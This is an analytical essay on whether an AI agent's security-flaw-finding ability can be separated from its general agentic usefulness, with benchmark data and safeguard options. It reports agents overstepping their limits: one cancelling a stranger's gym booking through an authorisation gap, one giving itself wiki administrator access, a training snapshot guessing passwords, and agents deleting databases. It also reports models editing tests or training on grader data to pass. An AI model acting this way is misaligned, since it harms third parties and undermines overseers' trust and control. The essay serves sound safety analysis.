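# Whether an AI agent's ability to find security flaws can be separated from its general usefulness

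## What finding a security flaw involves, and what separating it would mean

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's own software. Organisations use agents to write and repair code, process documents and answer customers. Agents that do this work well have also become good at finding security flaws, including gaps in the rules about who may do what on a computer system. Both people who defend systems and people who break into them want that skill. It would therefore help if developers could remove most of an agent's skill at finding flaws while keeping its general usefulness. Whether they can is an open question, and they disagree about where to intervene.

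Unlike a chatbot that answers one question at a time, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes three steps that the agent repeats: planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. The language model does the planning, but it only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns the text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies particular tools and sometimes a memory.

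Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program that crashes at start-up. The agent reads the code, changes a line, runs the program, reads the new error message and tries something else. Reid and colleagues point out that software suits this way of working because errors show up quickly and another program can check the result, which also gives developers a clear signal to train on. General agentic ability is skill at completing ordinary tasks of this kind, as measured by tests of coding, computer use and office work.

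### Two kinds of flaw

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to forbid. In one of its glossary definitions, NIST, the US standards institute, similarly calls it a weakness that someone could exploit to violate the system's security policy. Both definitions depend on what the owner intended, which owners often don't write down.

Some vulnerabilities are errors in how a program uses memory. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for the data it expects, and in older languages such as C nothing automatically stops it from writing past the end. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example in which a programmer reserves room for three identification numbers and then stores four. The fourth number overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer, and the program may crash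 or carry on with corrupted data. The consequences can be much worse if an outsider can choose the data that spills over, because the neighbouring memory may determine which instructions the program runs next. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI, calls such overflows "unforgivable defects", since memory-safe programming languages prevent them. They persist partly because rewriting old software in those languages takes a lot of work.

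The other kind is the authorisation gap, in which a system fails to check, or wrongly grants, permission for an action. MITRE's *CWE-639* describes a website that shows each customer a list of her own invoices. When she picks one, her browser sends its number to the server, which looks up the invoice and displays it. The server checks that she is logged in but not that the invoice is hers, so a request with a different number brings up another customer's invoice. In security terms, the server performs authentication (establishing who a user is) but not authorisation (deciding what that user may do).

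Gaps like this turn up in commercial products. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests built from flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. One of these flaws, in a commercial platform for AI developers called Lunary, let one user delete another user's project. An agent fixed it by adding a single condition to the deletion command, so that it worked only on projects belonging to the user's own organisation.

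Both kinds of flaw are common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorisation fourth, up from ninth a year earlier, and writing outside a buffer fifth, down from second. The narrower flaw on the invoice site ranks 24th. The same list counts 12 buffer-writing flaws that attackers had exploited, and none for missing authorisation. That zero probably understates the problem, because many authorisation flaws are in a single company's website and never appear in a public register.

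Finding an authorisation gap takes a different kind of reading from finding a memory error. Storing four numbers in a space for three is a mistake whatever the program is for, but a command that deletes a project is a flaw only if it is open to people the owner did not want using it. The automatic checks that Zhang and colleagues ran on server and database health could not have found the Lunary gap by themselves. MITRE rates automated code analysis as effective against some gaps of this type, but the analysis still needs information about which user should own which record.

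### Discovery, exploitation and patching

Work on a vulnerability has three stages. Discovery is finding the vulnerability. Exploitation is turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. Patching is changing the software so that the attack fails and everything else still works.

An attacker needs a flaw, which someone else may have discovered, and a way to exploit it. A defender needs to find and patch flaws, and can also use exploits to test the patches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that running an attack against the repaired program helps to show whether the repair worked. It cautions that a failed attack does not prove the program secure, and that a programmer who aims the repair at one particular attack may leave the root cause in place, so that a slightly different attack gets through.

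Bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, show how much exploitation defenders do. As Zhang and colleagues describe the process, an outside researcher finds a flaw and writes down how to reproduce it, and the organisation's staff follow those steps to confirm that the report is genuine. An intruder with the same report could follow the same steps. Security skill is dual use in the sense that it serves both defenders and attackers, and the work often looks the same for both.

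How much extra work it takes to exploit a flaw after finding it depends heavily on the kind of flaw. The invoice site requires almost none, because anyone who understands the authorisation gap already knows how to use it. A memory error can require much more. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of programs in memory to make attacks unreliable, and CSET notes that an attacker may have to control the program's state through several stages and keep the program running afterwards. A safeguard that blocked exploitation but permitted discovery would therefore give some protection against attacks on memory errors, but very little against attacks on authorisation gaps.

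Tests have to draw the line somewhere too. BountyBench has separate tasks for each stage:

- In Detect, the agent receives the code and a running copy of the system with no hint about where to look. It must produce an attack that works on the current version and fails on a version in which someone has repaired the flaw.
- In Exploit, the agent also receives a description of the flaw and must produce a specified attack.
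- In Patch, the agent receives the description and must change the code so that a prepared attack fails while the ordinary checks still pass.

In Detect, an agent that named the faulty line but could not demonstrate the attack would score nothing, so the score measures both discovery and some exploitation. Security tests commonly combine the two, which makes claims about "finding" flaws harder to interpret.

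The scores date from 2025 and don't measure what current models can do, but they show that an agent can do well at one stage and poorly at another. With up to three attempts at each task, OpenAI's Codex agent running the o3 model succeeded on 12.5% of Detect tasks, 47.5% of Exploit tasks and 90% of Patch tasks. The surrounding software also mattered, as two agents built on nearly the same model had opposite strengths. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model and reached 57.5% on Exploit and 87.5% on Patch. A simpler agent that Zhang and colleagues built around the same model's extended-reasoning mode reached 67.5% on Exploit and no more than 60% on Patch.

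### A definition of separation

Suppose we measure an agent's general agentic ability and its ability to find security flaws with suitable tests. The two abilities are separable if some change to the agent greatly lowers its flaw-finding score but barely changes its general score.

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks and finds 60 of 100 planted flaws. A change that left it completing 78 tasks and finding 10 flaws would separate the abilities well enough for most purposes. If every known way to reduce the flaws found to 10 also reduced the tasks completed to 40, no known method could separate the abilities. Most real results would fall between these cases, so separability is a matter of degree. It may also differ by stage. A developer might reduce an agent's skill at exploiting flaws but not at discovering them, which is a reason to measure the two separately where tests allow.

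The definition is easy to satisfy by accident. An agent that declines to look for flaws will score zero on a test of F but may have lost none of its skill, so F has to mean what the agent can do when someone gets it to try. The choice of tests for G matters just as much. Scheduling meetings has much less to do with security than debugging and code review do, so a developer who measured G by scheduling alone would conclude that lowering F doesn't reduce G. If newer models have both higher G and higher F, that doesn't show the two are inseparable, because more training could raise both even if a developer could still lower one alone.

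A developer, or an organisation that uses the agent, could try to separate usefulness from danger in five places. The table applies each to an agent collecting a customer's invoices from the faulty website.

| Place | What changes | On the invoice site |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer leaves security material or security tasks out of what the model learns from | The model never acquires much skill at recognising the gap |
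| Weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) | The developer removes the skill from a finished model | The model could once recognise the gap and no longer can |
| Answered requests | The model refuses security work, or a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or the model's internal activity, blocks it | A request to search the site for missing permission checks gets no help |
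| Disposition | The developer trains the agent to keep to what its user has authorised | The agent comes across the gap, leaves other customers' invoices alone and reports it |
| Surroundings | The organisation limits what the agent can reach | A gateway lets through only requests for invoices on an approved list |

Of these measures, only changes to training and to the weights are meant to lower F. The others separate the ability from its effects. A refusal leaves the skill intact, and it is available at full strength again if a user finds a wording that gets past the refusal or someone switches off the classifier. An agent with a good disposition could still use the gap, and a gateway does not change the model behind it. An agent's ability is what it can do, its disposition is what it tends to do, and its opportunity is what its surroundings let it do. Harm requires all three, so removing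 opportunity can protect a system even when F is very high.

Removing a skill and training a disposition are harder to distinguish than the table suggests, because both change the model's weights. A developer can tell them apart only by trying to bring the skill back. If a little retraining or a determined user restores it, the model had kept the ability and only stopped showing it.

Safeguards can also be grouped by who has to act, which engineers need to know. Capability-level safeguards act on the model or its answers, and include training choices, removal of skills, refusals and filters on requests. Despite their name, they need not reduce capability, and refusals are the clearest example. Architecture-level safeguards are part of the system around the model and limit what any agent can reach or do, however skilled it is.

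### Misuse and overreach

An AI agent that can find security flaws poses two dangers. One is misuse, where a person uses the agent to attack someone else's system. The other is overreach, where an agent doing a legitimate task exploits a flaw it finds along the way. For example, an accountant asks an agent for a company's invoices, and one is missing from the list. While looking for it, the agent opens other customers' records, which is an intrusion even though nobody asked for one.

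Some researchers use the word overreach more broadly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) applies it to an agent that phones an airport when the task did not require it, and to one that reads a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Neither involves a security flaw, because the agent already had the access it used. An out-of-scope action is any action that the person who set the task did not authorise, and overreach through a security gap is one kind.

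An AI agent can do serious damage by going beyond what it was authorised to do, even if it has no skill at finding security flaws. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a task in 2025. It also cites an agent in the code editor Cursor that erased the main database of a business, PocketOS, in 2026, along with the backup stored beside it. The paper treats such cases as failures of authorisation rather than capability, since an agent can complete its task and still do things its user never approved.

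Such behaviour is frequent in tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. They made every task achievable without exceeding the agent's instructions, but left the forbidden actions technically possible, on the principle that being able to delete a file does not amount to permission to delete it. Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Because nothing blocked those actions, the figure measures how willing agents were to take them. It does not measure how often an agent would use a flaw that it first had to find, though it gives little reason to assume that agents would hold back.

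Misuse and overreach call for different safeguards. Misuse usually begins with a request for security work, which the agent can refuse or a classifier can block, although the owner's own testers may send an identical request. Overreach begins with an ordinary request, such as collecting some invoices, that no filter could sensibly block. An organisation has to rely on the agent's disposition and on limits to what it can access to prevent overreach. Those limits protect less against misuse, because a person who runs an agent on their own computers also decides what it may connect to. A lower F would reduce both dangers, but it would also make the agent less helpful to the people who repair the flaws.

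## How ordinary agent work leads to security flaws

An agent may be able to find security flaws using only the skills it needs to fix bugs and do office work. If so, a developer cannot remove its ability to find flaws without damaging those other abilities. A hypothetical task shows how an agent could find a flaw with ordinary skills.

### A sales report with one file missing

A sales manager asks an agent to compile a quarterly report from five regional files on the company's server. The agent downloads four of them but gets an "access denied" error when it requests the northern region's file.

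Refusals like this are routine. *AC4A* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents, treats them as part of normal operation, because the user may not have granted a permission yet or the agent may be trying out its options. An expired login or a forgotten setting could also cause one. An agent that stopped at every error would be no use for repairing software, where the first attempt often fails, so its developers want it to find out what went wrong and keep trying.

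The agent reads the server's documentation and source code, both of which the manager's account can open. It learns that the server numbers every file in alphabetical order of region. The files it already has are 4101, 4102, 4104 and 4105, so the northern one is probably 4103. Debugging usually starts with the same kind of reading. A programmer finding out why an invoice shows the wrong total has to trace where the total comes from.

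Next the agent tests its guess on a file it already has. It requests the western region's file by number instead of by name, and gets the right file. Much of debugging consists of guessing a cause, changing one thing and looking at the result. Sometimes an agent has to build its test tools first. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement for a model released in July 2026, describes the model writing a market data feed for a trading firm and building its own test program because it had no live data to check the feed against. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent doing much the same in security work. To confirm a flaw in Apple's operating system, the agent wrote its own version of one side of a network protocol, because existing versions were too rigid for the test.

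Finally, the agent compares the documentation with the code. According to the documentation, users may open only their own team's files and files that another team has shared with them. The code that handles requests by name enforces this rule, but the code that handles requests by number checks whether the user is logged in and not who owns the file. The agent now knows what the system actually enforces, which differs from what its owner intended.

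Programmers look for the same kind of mismatch when they hunt ordinary bugs. Bajaj and colleagues, for example, found a flaw in Apple's code just below a comment. According to the comment, the program should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the code made the comparison the wrong way round. The mistake shipped in September 2023 and lasted until March 2026, although it was easy to spot for anyone who read those lines knowing what to look for.

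Interviews with people who find flaws for a living support the comparison. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) describes how penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems, hold a mental model of how software should behave and look for operations that make it behave differently. Some said their intuition came partly from having built similar software as developers. For *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Votipka interviewed 10 software testers and 15 hackers. Both groups described the same process for finding vulnerabilities: they learn how the program works, identify what a user can influence, try a range of inputs, and repeat until something looks wrong.

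### Where the helpful agent and the intruder part

The agent has now found an authorisation gap that nobody asked it to look for, but it hasn't opened anything it shouldn't. It can tell the manager which file it needs and ask her to arrange access, one of the responses *AC4A* supports. It can also tell whoever runs the server about the gap and deliver the report with one region marked as missing, or it can use the gap to request file 4103.

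The helpful agent and the intruder differ only in that last choice. Because an authorisation gap takes almost no extra work to exploit, the intruder needs no skill that the helpful agent lacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a similar view of people. In a comment under his essay *The Security Mindset* (2008), he agreed that the security mindset and the criminal mindset have deep similarities, and said the difference lies in how a person acts on what they notice.

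In August 2026, ABC News reported a case that closely resembles the sales report. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes how an Australian called Andrew asked an agent to book his gym classes, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, so he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and that it had tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved Andrew up to third. According to Willison (2026), the agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Specialists cited in Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* compared the flaw to a well-known type of authorisation gap.

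The agent could not put the other customer back on the list. Andrew then had it write to the software provider to explain the vulnerability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. The same agent had exploited the vulnerability before reporting it, when it should have reported it first.

The gym case also shows that an agent can do harm before it decides to use a gap. In the sales report case, the agent could test its guess on a file it already had and learn the rest from the source code. The gym agent tested its guess by cancelling a stranger's place, so the test was itself the intrusion. Trying something to see what happens is good practice on a programmer's own copy of a program, but it can do harm on somebody else's live system. An agent in that position has to report its suspicion without testing it.

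Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treated the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. Its account and the one in Tom's Hardware both rely on the ABC report, and Andrew works for an AI company, so this one story is weak evidence.

Controlled experiments have produced similar behaviour. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the security company Irregular built a simulated corporate network and gave agents routine tasks, with instructions that didn't mention security. In one test, a lead agent told a second agent to retrieve a document from the company's internal wiki. The wiki refused access, but the lead agent did not accept that as a reason to stop. The second agent read the wiki's source code, found a weakness in how it handled logins, gave itself administrator access and fetched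 the document. Irregular points out that agents often respond to "access denied" as a security researcher would, by investigating, whereas a typical employee would stop. The experiments show that ordinary work can lead to intrusion. Irregular found offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but its summary gives no figure, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### Repairing a check means noticing that it is missing

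Suppose the company now asks the agent to fix its file server. The repair is a single check that the server makes before sending a file, to confirm that the user is allowed to open it. To add this check, the agent has to notice that it is missing, which means finding the flaw. An agent that writes a new server has to think in the same way about every request a user could send, and an agent that reviews code has to do so for programs it didn't write. On this argument, finding and repairing flaws are the same skill put to different uses.

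A developer also can't easily list the knowledge to remove from a model. Bajaj and colleagues describe a missing authorisation check as "the absence of code tied to application-specific logic", which is why people struggle to write automatic rules for detecting one. A developer trying to make a model forget what these gaps look like would face the same difficulty, because the gaps have no standard appearance.

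Anthropic seems to accept some version of this argument. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Opus 5, explains that the model's classifiers let every user search source code for vulnerabilities. The company blocks such requests on Claude Fable 5, a more capable model. It made the change for Opus 5 so that coding customers could write more secure code. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which lack readable source code, because attackers use those searches more often.

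The thoroughness that helps an agent fix ordinary bugs can also help it with security. Anthropic reports that when it gave Opus 5 a real bug from a popular package manager, the model traced the bug to its source. Its repair also covered an unusual case that the community's own patch did not handle. A security patch needs the same care, or it may stop only one version of an attack.

The symmetry is weaker when the agent has to find the right place to look. In the BountyBench tests, one agent did far better at repairing flaws described to it than at detecting flaws without a hint. A developer might therefore hope for an agent that repairs whatever flaws people point out and rarely finds one by itself. Many human programmers are roughly like that. In a study of entries to a secure-programming contest, Votipka found that developers struggled with complex security concepts and did not recognise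 how small design decisions could create vulnerabilities.

Usefulness and flaw-finding can therefore be separated in people, at least to a degree. However, people who are useful but poor at finding flaws keep writing insecure software. An agent with the same blind spot would leave permission checks out of its code, and it would still get full marks on a coding test that only measured whether the program worked. Anyone who claims to have separated the two abilities without any drawback should have to show that the agent's code is still secure.

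### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often depends only on the result. If the sales report were a training task scored on whether it included all five regions, an agent that fetched file 4103 by number would get full marks, and one that stopped to ask would not. Training on enough tasks like this would make the agent better at getting round refusals and more inclined to do so.

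Two incidents from Anthropic's work with Opus 5 show how similar welcome and unwelcome results can be. In one, the model had to turn a drawing of a machine part into a 3D computer model, but the test deliberately gave it no way to view the drawing. Opus 5 wrote its own program to read the image, extracted the shape from the raw pixels and rebuilt the part. Anthropic says it did this repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup succeeded in five attempts.

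The other incident involved a snapshot of the model saved partway through training. During an evaluation, a service accidentally logged the snapshot out. The snapshot tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Anthropic describes attempts to reach a service by illegitimate means as very rare.

Each time, the model could not do the task directly and looked for another way. No rule stopped it from analysing pixels when it had no image viewer, but a login page is meant to keep out anyone who doesn't have the password. The snapshot may have been entitled to use the service, since it had been logged in until the accident, but that did not entitle it to guess its way back in. A scoring program that checked only the finished task would not distinguish these workarounds.

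The incidents are weaker evidence for a single ability than they might seem. Writing an image reader takes a lot of skill, but guessing common passwords takes so little that a much less capable model could have done it. The password incident shows what the snapshot was inclined to do when blocked. Both incidents show persistence, which is only one of the skills in the sales report.

Anthropic used other models to summarise about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. This turned up some in which the model worked around a restriction to reach a tool, credentials or information it was not meant to have, and others in which it edited or deleted tests to pass them. But a model isn't necessarily rewarded for what it does in training. Anthropic describes one episode in which a user asked only for an explanation, but the model also fixed a bug and received no reward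 for the fix. Developers can penalise overreach if their scoring program can detect it.

*From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model by the pseudonymous machine-learning researcher uberdavid, makes a bolder version of the training argument. Training tasks have flaws, and a model that finds one can score well without doing the work. In one test the essay describes, the model found the data that the grader would use to judge its forecasts and trained its forecasting program on that data. In another, it moved the slow part of a calculation outside the timed section. According to uberdavid, huge amounts of coding practice in imperfect environments reward a model for finding and breaking the designers' assumptions, which is also how people find unknown vulnerabilities.

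The essay presents this as informed speculation. Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model, though it has attributed Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvement. The examples fit the essay's theory, but they would also fit the simpler theory that a stronger model gets better at everything, including spotting a badly built test. If uberdavid is right, developers could remove one source of security skill by building training tasks with fewer flaws, but they would still be rewarding the model for debugging.

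### Do shared skills make one ability?

Flaw-finding could share several skills with debugging and still be a separate ability that a developer could remove, just as surgery shares cutting with butchery but also requires knowing how to keep a patient alive. Whether removal is possible depends on how much of flaw-finding is left once the shared skills are set aside. In the sales report example, it is hard to name anything the agent used that a good debugger would lack.

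Suppose, for illustration, that finding a security flaw takes four skills, that debugging takes the same four, and that the agent applies each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agent then succeeds at either task about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To cut its success rate at finding flaws to 10% by weakening all four skills equally, a developer would have to reduce each to about 56%, which would also cut its success rate at debugging to 10%.

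If flaw-finding also needs a fifth ingredient that debugging does not use, and the developer reduces that ingredient to 15%, flaw-finding falls to about 10% while debugging stays at 66%. Real skills are not independent and nobody knows the true percentages, but the abilities are still separable if flaw-finding depends heavily on something that ordinary work doesn't need.

Specialist knowledge is the most obvious thing that might separate finding security flaws from general usefulness. The hackers and testers Votipka interviewed had similar knowledge of the underlying systems. The most important difference was experience of finding vulnerabilities, which helped them recognise problems quickly and choose what to test. One hacker spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. After reading bug reports for similar programs, he went back to it and found a vulnerability in about a month.

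Bajaj and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they tried to exploit a flaw in Linux. Their agent spent two days trying and failing to get past a built-in protection. A human expert then saw that an unrelated networking component could help, and the agent completed the remaining steps. The expert supplied rare knowledge that ordinary debugging would seldom require.

That example concerns exploitation, but Bajaj and colleagues found that general-purpose models were already effective at discovering flaws in operating systems, device software and web applications. Their methods produced about 200 distinct crashes in the core of Linux, and more than 20 of the bugs received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. This partly supports the shared-skills argument. However, the researchers were security experts who designed the workflow, and they note that agents already know common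 vulnerability patterns. We therefore can't infer from their results how well a general-purpose model would do if a developer removed that knowledge.

Recognising an authorisation gap often requires knowledge of the business. Bajaj and colleagues describe a false alarm in which an agent reported that one user of a web application could reach another user's data. Under the business's rules, both users were supposed to have access to it, a fact that security training would not have taught the agent. An agent that compiles a company's sales reports may well know such facts, so in this respect ordinary office work can prepare an agent better than security expertise does.

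Attitude is another candidate for the fifth ingredient. In his 2008 essay, Schneier argued that security professionals think about how to make things fail, while good engineers think about how to make them work. He gave the example of a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname, and wondered who else could take a car that way. He also thought this attitude was much harder to teach than technical knowledge.

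Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly plan for storms and weak bolts, not for attackers who look for the weakest point. A programmer who ran his own company commented that he couldn't build things and look for ways to break them on the same day.

If agents resemble people in this respect, a developer might produce one that builds well but seldom thinks like an attacker. That would help against misuse, but much less against overreach. The agent compiling the sales report used the gap because it needed a file, not because it set out to make the server fail.

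Noticing a gap by accident is also different from searching for one, so an agent that stumbles on one gap in a file server has not shown that it could examine a large program methodically. Six of Votipka's ten testers gained some of their experience by coming across security flaws while chasing ordinary bugs, but this was slow and haphazard compared with a search guided by experience. Agents have trouble with searches too. When Bajaj and colleagues used agents to look for flaws in Windows drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware, most of the suspected vulnerabilities were false. Simply asking an agent to point out the flaws in a device's software produced guesses that were often wrong and hard to check.

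This difference is hard to rely on because the method need not come from the model. When Bajaj and colleagues searched Apple's operating system, they prompted the agent with every combination of program module and type of flaw, then tested its findings on a version of the system that detects memory errors. A person who wants to misuse an agent can supply the same kind of structure in a script. Weakening the model's own sense of method would make it worse at long debugging jobs without affecting that script. An agent can also overreach without doing any search.

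### What the argument predicts

This reasoning provides no measurement, but it suggests which flaw-finding skills will be hardest to remove from an agent. An agent that can debug a permission system and knows what the owner intended has nearly everything it needs to spot a missing check. Developers will probably have little success removing that skill from an agent that still writes secure code. Removing the ability to attack well-protected software looks more promising, because such attacks can depend on specialist knowledge that ordinary work rarely uses.

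If the shared-skills argument is right, models will also get better at finding flaws without security training, perhaps quite suddenly. In the invented example, raising each of the four skills from 70% to 90% raises success from 24% to 66%. It would be strong evidence against the argument if a model reviewed and repaired permission code as well as its rivals but kept missing the same gaps in unflagged code, even when its users tried hard to get it to find them.

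## Whether security skill rises and falls with general ability

If debugging and flaw-finding draw on the same skills, a model's scores on ordinary tasks should predict its scores on security tasks. Researchers can check this by comparing existing models. The comparison can't prove that the two abilities are inseparable, because it doesn't test whether changing a model could separate them. But a model that was strong at ordinary work and weak at security would show that the combination is possible.

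AI models that do well on one general test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on 10 common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. A factor is a hypothetical quantity that would explain why scores rise together, much as psychologists use general intelligence to explain people's test scores. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

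However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used a much smaller sample, found a correlation of only 0.04 between a code-writing test and a test of difficult general knowledge. A shared factor therefore doesn't guarantee that every pair of abilities is correlated, so security skill has to be compared with general ability directly.

### How far each model sits from the line

The usual method is to plot each model with its general score on the horizontal axis and its security score on the vertical axis, then fit a straight line to the points. A model's residual is its height above or below that line. A large positive residual means the model is better at security than its general ability would predict.

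The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published enough scores for a small version of this comparison, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six models have full scores on both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. On PortBench, a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI keeps the tasks private so developers can't train on them. CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

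| Model | PortBench (software) | CTF-Archive (security) | Security score the line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41 | 32 | 33.8 | −1.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 34.4 | +4.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 60 | 46 | 50.1 | −4.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 50.7 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 65.5 | +5.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 80.1 | 65.6 | 67.3 | −1.7 |

On the best-fitting line, the security score is 0.856 times the software score, minus 1.3. The correlation is 0.97, and no model is more than about 5 points from the line. The standard errors on the security scores are around 3 points. Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model best known for hacking, is slightly below the line, so its security skill on these two tests is about what you would expect from its software skill.

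Six models is a very small sample, and general progress could produce a high correlation even between unrelated skills. Security tests also involve a lot of ordinary agent work, so part of the correlation comes from the tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that when GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated network attack, it could not tell whether the model lacked security skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

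CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability number, θ, and each task a difficulty number, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability increases further. CAISI fits one θ per model across five domains, including security, and chose this simple version partly because it predicted results well. This version assumes a common ability, so its good predictions are encouraging for the shared-skills argument but don't test it.

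CAISI also estimates security ability separately, and for GLM-5.2 the two estimates differ slightly. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its security ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Small gaps like this are not unusual and appear in other subjects too. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's models have mostly scored higher on software, and lower on mathematics, than their general ability would predict.

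### Epoch AI's seven months

Researchers often express a residual in months by dividing a model's distance above the trend line over time by how much the line rises each month. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a general capabilities index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.17 points a month. A model 7 points above the line is therefore about 6 months ahead of trend (7 ÷ 1.17).

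Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies this approach to security, pooling about fifteen benchmarks into a security index. The benchmarks include capture-the-flag challenges, simulated company networks, smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), and known flaws in web applications and in the software that runs web pages. Most measure exploitation, and only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence.

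Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on the smart contracts, AISI's simulated networks and two new exploitation benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

On ExploitBench, a model receives one of 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and builds the most powerful attack it can. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also took full control of the engine in 21 of the 41 cases, which no other model did with the standard software. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview built a working attack from the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases,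 compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Some early comparisons found no jump, but they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis, relies on CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 old flaws that a model has to trigger. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the existing trend. The disagreement depends on whether CyberGym can still distinguish strong models. Epoch AI suspects it barely can, because the instructions don't make clear that a model must use the flaw it was given. When any crash counts, the best models succeed at least 95% of the time, so they may be losing points mainly for triggering the wrong flaw. If that is right, similar scores near the top are weak evidence of similar skill, and the newer tests deserve more weight.

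Even if Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in security is real, most of it could reflect a jump in general ability rather than a separate gain in security skill. On Anthropic's own version of the general index, the model scored about 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 points a month, so it was roughly five months ahead. The two-month difference is well within Epoch's interval, and the two trend lines cover different sets of models.

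### Why the discovery evidence is less clear

Epoch found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, so it used counts of flaws that companies had disclosed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May.

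That spike is weaker evidence than it looks, because higher spending could also explain it. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on looking and found the same number of flaws per dollar as before, they would have produced the same rise with no improvement in the model. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to separate the effect of spending from that of a better model. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the spike as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale, which is a more modest claim than that one model had become much better at finding them.

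Reports on Mythos Preview's security skill are mixed. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks said it and other leading models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Both companies had free access through Anthropic's programme, so they aren't neutral. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, reported that it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

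Curl is a hard case because those earlier tools had already searched it and may have left very little to find. Epoch concluded that models were already very good at discovery before Mythos Preview, whose advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. The reduction in false alarms comes partly from its skill at exploitation, since a model that can attack a suspected flaw can check whether it is real. A safeguard that blocked exploitation would therefore also make discovery less reliable, including for defenders.

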